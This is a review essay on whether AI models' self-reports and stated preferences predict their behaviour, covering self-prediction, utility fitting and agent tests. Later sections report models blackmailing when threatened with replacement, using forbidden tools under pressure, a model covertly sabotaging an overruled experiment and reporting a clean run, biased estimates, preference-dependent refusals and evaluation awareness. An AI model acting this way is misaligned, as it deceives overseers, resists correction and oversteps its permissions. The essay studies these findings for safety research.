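Blandfort and Pawar did not detect better self-prediction in more capable models. On four tests without long agent tasks, the correlations between direct self-reports and behaviour were only 0.02 higher for the three leading models than for the smaller ones. The confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so the improvement could be several times the overall average correlation of 0.04. When the models were shown the exact items, the average correlation was 0.36 for the leading models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. The leading models did just as well when they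 were asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. In each training example, the model was given a few yes/no questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with yes. The correct answer was the model's measured rate of yes answers.

This training changed the behaviour as well as the predictions. The researchers measured how much more often a model endorsed something when that meant saying yes rather than no. On average, this gap changed by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and 4 points in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A trained model's predictions may therefore fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar name Llama as another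 example, but Llama's predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old (0.74), even though its behaviour had changed the most.

The training also did not give models a general ability to predict their own behaviour. Some models improved on some of the original tests, but no version of the training improved predictions consistently across them.

### Models that never misbehaved

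Blandfort and Pawar excluded nine of the 108 combinations of model and test because the model never showed the behaviour being tested. Most of these involved Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in the tests of tool misuse and harmful actions. Correctly predicting 0% in these cases does not improve a model's correlation.

Direct self-reports were 19 points too low on average, but including the nine excluded cases would reduce that figure to about 17 points if the models had correctly predicted 0% in all of them. The study is therefore better evidence about models that misbehave in some situations than about models that appear safe in all of them.

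Those models may not be as safe as they appear. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and Blandfort and Pawar's controls cannot detect it. If a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, its good behaviour would not be evidence of how it behaves in real use. An inaccurate prediction would also be harder to interpret, since it could be right about ordinary use but wrong about the test.

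### How far the studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from asking models to predict different things. Binder and colleagues trained models on thousands of examples, then asked them to predict one reply to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar mainly asked models without such training to predict how often they would behave a certain way across many situations. The findings largely agree where the studies overlap. Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves poorly before training, and even afterwards they predicted their own sycophancy no better than another model did.

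Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama-3.3-70B the same kind of training that Binder and colleagues used. The model's accuracy in predicting single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. A model can evidently learn to predict its next reply without learning how it tends to behave. The gain in accuracy replicates the effect of the training, but Blandfort and Pawar did not test whether another model could have learned to make the same predictions.

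The findings about trained habits are compatible with the negative results, because a model trained to gamble can correctly say that it prefers risk and still be unable to say which gambles it would refuse. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations measure only knowledge of specific choices like these.

Studies disagree about whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour, meaning that they can predict it better than other models can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no privileged access in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B after training them to judge claims about their own behaviour. Each model judged claims about itself no better than the other model did when trained on the same information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped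 predict it more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from models' access to their own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which do not write out such reasoning, also showed the advantage.

Researchers also disagree about what Binder and colleagues' result means. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* warns that a model may predict its own behaviour better than another model can predict it simply because the two were trained differently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related argument: models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. It concludes that models have an advantage in predicting themselves because they can use their own learned concepts, but that this does not show explicit awareness of how they work. A useful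 test would compare a model's predictions of its own behaviour with a near-identical model's predictions of the same behaviour. If the near-identical model did almost as well, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model when nobody can test the one in question. This should work well for behaviours that models share, such as reward hacking, where a model's own rates correlated at 0.89 with the other models' average. For breaking the airline's rules, the correlation was −0.09, so the other models' average did not help predict which requests would lead a particular model to break them.

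## Stated preferences and the choices models make

Researchers can also study what a model values by having it choose between outcomes, instead of asking it to describe itself or predict its own behaviour. Economists distinguish a stated preference, which is what someone says they prefer, from a revealed preference, which is what their choices imply. If a shopper says she prefers organic food but always buys the cheapest vegetables, her stated and revealed preferences conflict. The distinction is less clear for a language model, because it often makes a "choice" by typing A or B in reply to a question, with no consequences.

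### Fitting a scale to paired choices

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, turned such choices into a scale with a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Suppose a model must choose between saving 60 giant pandas and saving 60 giraffes. The method assumes that the value of each outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, with an average of μ and a variance of σ², and that the model picks whichever is higher at the time. If the values follow bell curves, the probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j is

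P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the model chooses i about 76% of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 92%. If the gap is 1 but both variances are 4, it falls to 64%. A program searches for the averages and variances that make the recorded choices most probable. Researchers call the fitted averages utilities.

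The usual check is whether the utilities predict choices that the program did not use. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes were saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals, and political policies. For each type of outcome they held back 5% of the pairs, and the utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices in them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

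Some of those choices were easy to predict because the religious outcomes differed in how many people would be saved. Every model's three favourites involved 1,000 people and its three least favourite involved one, so a guess that the model would save more people would often have been right. The policies had no such numbers, but the utilities still predicted 92.1% of the choices between policies, so the models' rankings were consistent in less obvious cases too.

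These rankings worry safety researchers because they can include preferences that no developer intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. But a model can produce a consistent ranking without treating it as a goal. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank a list of names alphabetically, which they did almost perfectly. Choices made by that rule would fit a utility scale very well, but the fit would not show that the models cared about alphabetical order. Consistency shows that a model applies a stable rule when it answers this type of question. Researchers have to test separately whether the rule also predicts the model's other behaviour, which is called predictive validity.

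The fitting procedure also returns numbers when a model has no preference. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms for a user and calculated how much extra each model would pay for a feature such as a harbour view. Several small models kept picking the first room regardless of its features, and some fits implied that a higher price made a room more attractive. The figures for the larger models were sensible, but they rose when the prompt described a business traveller and fell when it described a student. A good travel assistant should adjust in this way, so the figures describe a model given a particular prompt rather than the model alone.

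Framing can have a similar effect without any information about a user. Cook, Palmer and colleagues (2025) found that most models favoured equal splits when dividing money between themselves and others, and that their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than people usually show in experiments. Rewording the prompt to hide the social setting reliably made the models keep more for themselves.

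### Values in the abstract and in a dilemma

Several studies from 2025 compared the principles that models endorse with their choices in described situations. Zhou and Ackerman report that Gu, Wang and Han used detailed scenarios for this comparison, and that Shen, Clark and Mitra built ValueActionLens, a test of whether models choose actions that fit their stated values. Xu and colleagues found that models often act inconsistently with positions they have endorsed, whether on opinions, ethical values or the application of a theory.

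*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRiskDilemmas, a set of dilemmas produced by Chiu and colleagues. Chiu and colleagues drew 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand each of 1,040 short questions, such as whether the model would lie to save a sick child, into ten detailed scenarios with two possible actions. A model's choices show which values it puts first when they conflict. Slama and colleagues note that these priorities also predicted results on a separate safety test, but the comparison was between models, so it does not show that a model's values predict which situations will lead that model to behave badly.

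Researchers call the choices in these dilemmas "revealed" preferences, although the model is still answering a question about an imaginary case. The dilemmas specify an action and a context, while an abstract question like "Is truthfulness more important than privacy?" does not. If the two answers differ, the model may be failing to follow its values, or the abstract question may just have been too vague to determine a choice in the dilemma.

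### What a forced choice hides

Most of these tests make the model pick one of two options. Consider three invented models that have to choose between truthfulness and privacy, with software that always picks the most likely answer:

| The model's tendency | Forced choice | Choice with neutral options |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly favours truthfulness | Truthfulness | Truthfulness |
| Is almost indifferent, with a slight lean to truthfulness | Truthfulness | Equal |
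| Favours truthfulness in some cases and privacy in others | Truthfulness | Depends |

The forced choice makes the three models look identical. Repeating it does not distinguish them, because the software gives the same answer each time. One recorded answer can stand for several views, as a yes can in a survey of people.

Mahajan and colleagues tested how much this matters. They asked 24 models to compare pairs of abstract values and to respond to 3,000 of the dilemmas. They then ranked the 16 values for each model twice, once from each set of answers, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with a rank correlation.

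When models had to choose an option in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, agreement between their stated preferences and their choices varied widely from model to model. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas, agreement rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could give neutral answers in both parts, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models.

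Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to removing weak preferences. They exclude neutral answers from the rankings, so a comparison that a model would otherwise have decided on a slight preference no longer counts as much as one decided on a strong preference. This explanation is plausible, but excluding neutral answers leaves little data for some models. Between 48.2% and 100% of answers to the abstract comparisons were neutral. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if each pair counts once, a model that is neutral on 90% of them gives only 12 decisive answers for ranking all 16 values.

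The fall has a similar cause. Many models answered nearly every dilemma with "depends" or "equal preference" when they could, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. A correlation near zero under those conditions therefore mostly shows that the models declined to choose, and is not evidence that they acted against their values.

The answer options can even change the conclusion about whether agreement improves as AI models become more capable. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, more capable models showed closer agreement when only the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.58). With forced choices in both parts, the correlation was −0.2, which could be due to chance.

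Dilemmas with a neutral option are the better guide to how a chatbot will respond to users' dilemmas. A chatbot that replies "it depends" has shown how it behaves in that conversation, and treating the reply as missing data discards that result. Forced dilemmas are the better guide to how an agent will act when it must either send an email or not send it, because it has no neutral option unless it can stop and ask.

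Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models' choices match their stated values by putting each model's own ranking of values into its system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. A few small models became slightly more consistent, but many models became less so, including all the Claude models.

### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

Slama and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared models' preferences with their behaviour on tasks in which a user wants help. They measured the preferences of five unnamed leading models among 72 entities that could receive donations. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs five times, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which rank chess players by whom they beat. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

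They then measured behaviour in separate queries, so the earlier answers could not influence it. No prompt told the models to act on their preferences. When a simulated user asked which of two entities to give money to, the advice correlated with the model's preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These are among the highest correlations between any model's statements and its behaviour, but the two questions are very similar. The advice matched the paired preferences even more closely than the direct rankings did, which suggests that models give almost the same answer to "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" The correlation is also not a concern if a model ranks a charity highly because it thinks the charity does good work, since the model should then recommend that charity. The prompt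 also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences. Still, a user who asks for advice would not know that the model's ranking was already fixed.

Preferences also predicted refusals. In the advice test, Slama and colleagues had each reply start with a statement agreeing to help, to limit refusals. They then asked for the same advice without this step, repeating each request until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times. All five models took more attempts for entities they preferred less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

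The reasons models gave for refusing changed too. Three of the models described the choice as a personal one for the user in 96 to 99% of their refusals involving the best-liked quarter of entities. For the least-liked quarter, this fell to between 51 and 61%, and in many of the other refusals the models gave their need to stay neutral as the reason. A user who saw only one refusal could not tell that the model would have answered, or refused differently, if the question had been about another charity.

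The link was much weaker when the user wanted correct answers rather than advice. Models answered yes/no questions about short passages, and the prompt said the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named entity. Two of the five models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One showed signs of the opposite, and the other two showed no significant link.

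The correlation of 0.64 measures how consistently accuracy rose with preference, not how much it rose. That model's accuracy went from 88.9% for the entities it liked least to 89.5% for those it liked most, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. With so many questions, even a tiny difference can produce a consistent ranking. A user would not notice the difference, but it could matter to someone who wants to know whether preferences affect performance at all.

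Slama and colleagues found no effect on harder tasks in which an agent used a web search, a command line and Python. However, they tested only the five most and five least preferred entities for each model. One benchmark had 53 tasks, so five attempts per task and entity gave 1,325 attempts for each group of entities. If the attempts were independent and about half succeeded, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be nearly 4 percentage points. The comparison would not have detected an effect as small as the one on the reading questions, and Slama and colleagues warn that this part of the study had little statistical power.

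The researchers wanted to know whether models might sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than they can. They tested a precondition for sandbagging, that preferences influence behaviour without an instruction, but did not measure sandbagging directly. The precondition held for advice but not reliably for performance.

### Working for a preferred outcome

A model has little room to improve its accuracy on yes/no questions by trying harder. Zhou and Ackerman used tasks in which quality can vary more: persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. They told a model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was judged the best. The two versions of the prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of that model's fitted ranking in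 one version and the bottom third in the other.

Three LLM judges compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcome. They saw each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the piece shown first. If preferences work as incentives, the piece written for the preferred outcome should win more often. The table, which excludes ties, shows how often it did, along with the results of other comparisons.

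| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for the greatest effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The utilities that predicted 94.4% of a model's choices barely predicted the quality of its work. The preferred outcome did not clearly help in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

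The plea for effort, tested with the same tasks and judges, made a clear difference in 25 of the 28 combinations. The 51.2% therefore cannot be explained by judges being unable to tell good work from bad, or by models already doing their best whatever the prompt offered. When Zhou and Ackerman compared work done for a preferred outcome with work from the prompt without the plea, the judges chose the work done for the preferred outcome 48.6% of the time. Offering a preferred outcome did not improve the work, although there was room for improvement.

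The plea is less useful as a measure of how sensitive the judges were to quality, because it also made the texts longer, by about 66 words on average in the failure reports, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. The effect was smallest for translations, which leave less room for extra material, with 61.8% of wins. If a preferred outcome made a model's work slightly better without making it longer, these judges might have missed the improvement. But Zhou and Ackerman also looked for differences in length, vocabulary and features such as depth of argument, and found none that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

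They tested two further explanations and found support for neither. Larger gaps in utility did not produce more wins, as they might have if the chosen outcomes had been too close together in value. Allowing step-by-step reasoning on the essays also made no difference, as it might have if the models had needed time to consider what was at stake.

The study is good evidence against a strong incentive in these seven models, but a small effect remains possible. More than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties, and the confidence interval for the win rate extends to 53.6%. That is 3.6 points above chance, compared with 26.8 for the plea, so preferences could still have up to about a seventh of the plea's effect. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

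The result for harmful outcomes complicates Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that fitted preferences do not motivate models. Models did worse work for a harmful cause than for no cause, even after outright refusals were removed, so information about what the work would lead to did affect its quality. Zhou and Ackerman treat this result separately because they chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and did not measure each model's own ranking of them. But in three of the four domains of the main test, both outcomes involved saving someone or something. A model may do worse work for a cause it has learned to reject without distinguishing between a good outcome and a better one.

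### Persistence with a failing payment

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a connection between stated preferences and effort that Zhou and Ackerman did not. The researchers gave an agent a bitcoin wallet and told it to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, such as an animal charity or a political organisation. The payment tool always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times the agent tried before giving up, over 50 runs for each recipient.

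In separate sessions, the researchers asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how much it would like a $10 donation to go to each recipient. The correlation between this rating and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Betley and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory, and it used only about 15 recipients for each model. With so few, a correlation has to be at least about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and only Claude's clearly meets that threshold. They also stopped some of Gemini's longest runs after 300 turns, which makes its averages too low for the recipients it tried hardest to pay.

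Claude and Gemini made the most attempts when they could choose the recipient themselves, even compared with runs in which the researchers had assigned the same recipients. Having a choice made no such difference for GPT-5.5. All three models refused to pay a charity linked to Hamas, and GPT-5.5 usually refused to pay American political campaigns. The researchers left refusals out, but giving up after two attempts could be a milder form of the same reluctance. The correlation may therefore reflect the models' reluctance to pay some recipients more than their eagerness to help others.

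In another experiment, Betley and colleagues had models rate leisure activities and then, in a separate session, act as a tiebreaker for friends who wanted an activity picked completely at random. GPT and Gemini models, and some Claude models, more often picked the activities they had rated highly. The models might have been choosing what was best for the friends, so the researchers also collected ratings of how good each activity would be for them. The models' own preferences usually explained the bias better, but for Claude Opus 4.8 at a high reasoning setting, the friends' welfare did.

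Most of the other experiments in *Value Leakage* did not ask models what they valued. In one, a user asked for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned that a good cause would receive money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure down to 36 million, while repeatedly claiming that it was ignoring the bet. Across many runs, estimates from most models shifted towards whichever side of the threshold helped the good cause. This is evidence that the consequences of an answer can influence it. But because the researchers inferred the preference from the behaviour it was meant to explain, the experiment cannot show whether a stated preference would have predicted that behaviour.

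### Preferences fitted to games

Another possibility is that models have preferences that affect their behaviour, but standard questions measure them badly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* by inferring the preferences that would best explain models' choices in games.

In one game, two players each receive 10 tokens and decide how many to contribute to a common project. Suppose each token returns 0.6 to the player who contributes it and 0.8 to the other player. Contributing all 10 costs the model 4 tokens and gives its partner 8. If the model puts a weight a on its partner's payoff and 1 − a on its own, the value of contributing is

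(1 − a) × (−4) + a × 8 = 12a − 4

which is positive when a is above one third. A model that contributes should therefore have a weight of more than a third, provided that it works out the consequences and acts on them. A model that picked at random would also contribute about half the time, and a researcher who ignored that possibility might mistake carelessness for moderate generosity.

Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the preferences and the mistakes together. Their formula makes an action more likely the higher its value:

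P(action) ∝ e^(β × value)

The model chooses at random when β is 0 and nearly always takes the best action when β is large. Other terms allow for the model looking only one round ahead, repeating its previous move and occasionally choosing at random. The preferences cover the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between the two and an effect on the environment.

They tested three open models of about 30 billion parameters on this game and two others, one about preventing a shared loss and one about a resource that can run out. The same models also completed 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five designed for the study. In most, the models chose how to divide money or how much to give up for an environmental benefit. Preferences estimated from these tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. But a version of the formula fitted to one game did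 help predict choices in the others.

This suggests that the models' behaviour has some stability that the preference tests do not capture. But the games resemble each other more than they resemble the tests. In each game, a model chooses a number from 0 to 10 over as many as five rounds, against a partner with a known rule, so part of what carries over may be a way of playing this type of game. Most of the models also had personas that specified what to value, such as their own gain or the environment. Using the same persona in two games could produce similar behaviour in both, which would be little evidence of the preferences a model has without a persona. The personas were the same in the preference tests, however, so they cannot explain why behaviour in one game predicted behaviour in another better than the tests did.

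### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that preferences matter when the user's instructions leave the model something to decide. A user who asks which charity to support has not said what would make one better, so the model has to use some ranking to answer. A user who tells a model to send money has not said how many errors to tolerate. By contrast, a user who asks for the best possible essay has already said what to aim for, and a question about a passage has a correct answer. Slama and colleagues similarly propose that training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of preferences on performance.

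They also suggest that training in helpfulness may merely override preferences, which could then reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with weaker training. But the preferences may instead be shallow associations from training text that produce a tidy ranking and have little influence on anything else. Researchers could test these two interpretations by reducing the training in helpfulness, but nobody in these studies tried that.

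The tests also differed in how directly the work produced the outcome. In the payment test, the task was to pay the recipient, while in the writing competition the outcome depended on beating other entries and on a sponsor keeping a promise. By the compatibility principle, a rating of "$10 is donated to UNICEF" should predict attempts to pay UNICEF better than it predicts the quality of a translation.

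Finally, the studies used different models and measures. The payment test used three leading models and a simple count, while the writing test used mostly smaller or open models and a panel of judges who called more than half the pairs a tie. Giving the same models the same recipients in both tasks would help separate these explanations. The difference in results would be due to the task if ratings predicted payment attempts but not essay quality in every model, and due to the models if ratings predicted both in the leading models and neither in the others.

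## Agent tests and records of real use

An agent that controls an email account or a company's servers can do harm directly, while a chatbot can only write a reply. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that researchers cannot learn how safe an agent is by questioning the language model inside it. They object to any test that gives a model a short description, usually of an imaginary situation, and treats the answer as evidence of a broad tendency such as safety. They count AIRiskDilemmas and *Utility Engineering* among such tests, and the objection applies equally to situational judgment tests.

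In one of their example tests, the model is told that it is looking after a child and can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. A model can pick the right answer just by knowing which action people approve of.

### Two assumptions and four differences

Anyone who uses such answers to judge an agent has to assume that they carry over to the model's behaviour inside a scaffold, the software that feeds an agent information, carries out its commands and stores its memory. They also have to assume that behaviour carries over between situations, so that an agent that is honest about an invoice will be honest about a failed experiment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the scaffold, which they think researchers have neglected. They expect the carry-over to fail because of four differences:

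| | A model answering a question | An agent at work |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One short description that states the important facts | A stream of messages, files and tool results from which it has to infer them |
| Outputs | Usually one of a few listed answers | Commands that it can combine into long sequences |
| Interaction | Usually one reply | Many steps, with feedback after each |
| Internal processing | No memory of other sessions | Stored notes, and plans that the scaffold prompts it to make |

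They illustrate the differences with a pair of inputs. One is a tidy question about a model used inside an AI company. The model is told that, according to an email, a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow. It has access to the file system and could secretly copy itself, and the question is whether it will.

The other input is a cluttered workspace. Colleagues arrange lunch in one chat channel and joke about a rival's new agent in another. A document viewer shows the fire safety policy. A cheerful email says that a new version of the company's model will arrive tomorrow, and a file browser shows a folder of instructions for updating internal models. Nobody mentions copying anything. To misbehave, the agent would have to work out that the update replaces it, notice that it could make a copy, and then make one.

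Under the compatibility principle, asking a model whether it would copy itself matches the act well in everything except context. It is hard to say whether that difference would make models copy themselves more or less often than they say they would. A model might answer no and still copy itself when a copy would help with a long task, or answer yes and never notice the opportunity.

The two inputs illustrate the argument but do not test it. They also differ in content, because the email never says that the new version has had more safety training. An experiment would need to give the model the same facts in both inputs and change only how it learns them.

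### Evidence on the carry-over

The most relevant evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is about refusals. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out when acting as agents. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with agents that control a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a badly behaved model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

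Scaffolds also change what a model can do. A simple scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Another raised the share of o1-preview's machine learning solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. These results support the argument only indirectly, since an agent that plans better is not necessarily less honest.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also note that trivial changes of wording can change models' answers. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what its training forbids, are a further problem because asking a model how it would respond to a jailbreak does not test it with one. Jailbreaks work especially well over long conversations.

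All this is good evidence that agents and chatbots behave differently. But even if the answers understated every model's misconduct, they could still rank the models correctly. To settle this, researchers would need to compare the same models' answers and agent behaviour on the same tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and the question is open, and they accept that questionnaires may be valid for risks that arise only in chat.

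They suggest validating any safety test by training models to have a known bad tendency and checking whether the test detects it across different scaffolds and situations. This would show that the test can detect the tendency, but not that it would catch a model that hides the tendency when tested.

### Forbidden tools under pressure

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) observed what agents chose to do and asked the models about the rules. They used language models to generate 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which includes an agent copying itself or acquiring resources. People reviewed the scenarios and removed incoherent ones. Each scenario gives the agent a job and two simulated tools that could each finish it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and describe the harm it would cause.

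The permitted tool never works. Whenever the agent uses it correctly, the agent gets an error message and learns that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. It then receives up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure, some from senior managers. Depending on the version, the messages describe a deadline, financial losses, scarce computing resources, a threat to replace the agent, an offer of more power, or weak oversight. Sehwag and colleagues call the version about weak oversight "evaluation awareness", but it does not involve the agent recognising that it is being tested.

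A run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool. The table shows six of the 12 models and the overall average.

| Model | Before any pressure | By the end | By the end, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
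| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

These results challenge the assumption that behaviour carries over between situations. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o behaved almost equally well at the start but very differently by the end. By then, o4-mini had used the forbidden tool in 4.3% of biosecurity scenarios but 31.3% of cybersecurity scenarios. Changing a tool's name so that it referred to enabling "direct log access" instead of forcing "privilege escalation" also made misuse more likely, even though the warnings stayed the same.

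Pressure may not explain the whole rise, because an agent also has more chances to misbehave, with 12 turns before the first pressure message and up to 156 in total. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in each of the 13 stages, regardless of the messages, it would have used the tool in about 47% of scenarios by the end (1 − 0.953¹³), almost exactly the observed rate. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, half the observed rate, so its behaviour did get worse during the run. Replacing the pressure messages with 12 neutral reminders would show how much of that change was due to pressure and how much to repeated errors.

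When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models said no in over 99% of scenarios, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the misuse. Sehwag and colleagues describe this as a gap between what models know and what they do. However, the models had not said what they would do. A fairer test of self-report would ask how often the models would use the forbidden tool if the permitted one kept failing. Blandfort and Pawar asked comparable questions about other behaviour, and the models' predictions were too low on average.

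The average of 46.9% describes models from 2025 or earlier when breaking a rule is the only way to finish a task. It does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, where the permitted tool usually functions.

### The blackmail scenario and later tests

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study in which models from several developers acted as agents in fictional scenarios. When someone threatened their goals or existence, the models resorted to blackmail without being asked, at rates of up to 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). The users' requests were harmless.

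A year later, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had done so in this test. It attributed the earlier behaviour largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. That training had been enough for chatbots but not for agents, which supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument.

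In another Anthropic experiment, researchers used honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to those examples reduced it to 3%. The researchers then achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of examples in which a user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice. This is evidence that training a model to give better advice can improve how it acts, but it does not show that one can predict a model's actions from its advice.

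Anthropic also found that a good result on one test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial honeypots, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in current models. In one fictional scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project lead has overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that the run had finished without errors. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked whether there had been any local changes.

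Here, the model's report of its own past behaviour depended on the question. The model had room to omit the sabotage when asked for a summary, but not when asked a specific question. This is a single transcript, so it cannot show how often specific questions produce honest answers.

Across 20 runs of the scenario, Gemini interfered with the experiment 19 times and concealed it 11 times. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models all interfered sometimes, but always openly.

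### Why agent tests are also indirect evidence

Agent tests are closer to real use than questionnaires, but they can still fail to measure what researchers want to know. One reason is evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may go along with what it takes to be a story about a rogue AI.

Anthropic's reported blackmail rate of zero has this problem. In the system card published with Claude Haiku 4.5, the company withheld its full results for the blackmail scenario and two related ones. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model had often said it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real situation. The absence of blackmail since then may reflect better training, recognition of a well-known test, or both.

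Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%). The margin of error on that difference is about 44 percentage points, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether suspecting a test affects the model's behaviour. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

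*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an experiment that added to the blackmail scenario a statement that the deployment was real. The model, a version of Qwen3.6-27B with further training, blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs without the statement, and in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 with it, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared. These differences could be due to chance. The model may also not have believed the statement, since someone writing a test could easily include one.

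The choice of scenario also affects the measured failure rate. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models. Suppose researchers try 200 scenarios, and a model misbehaves half the time in one of them and never in the others. Twenty runs of that one scenario would produce about ten failures, although the average rate over all 200 is 0.25%. The search also makes comparisons between models unfair, since a model may look safe only because nobody adapted a scenario to it. For this reason, Lynch and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models.

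### How much a clean record rules out

Small numbers of runs are a further limit, especially for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then

P(no failures in n runs) = (1 − p)ⁿ

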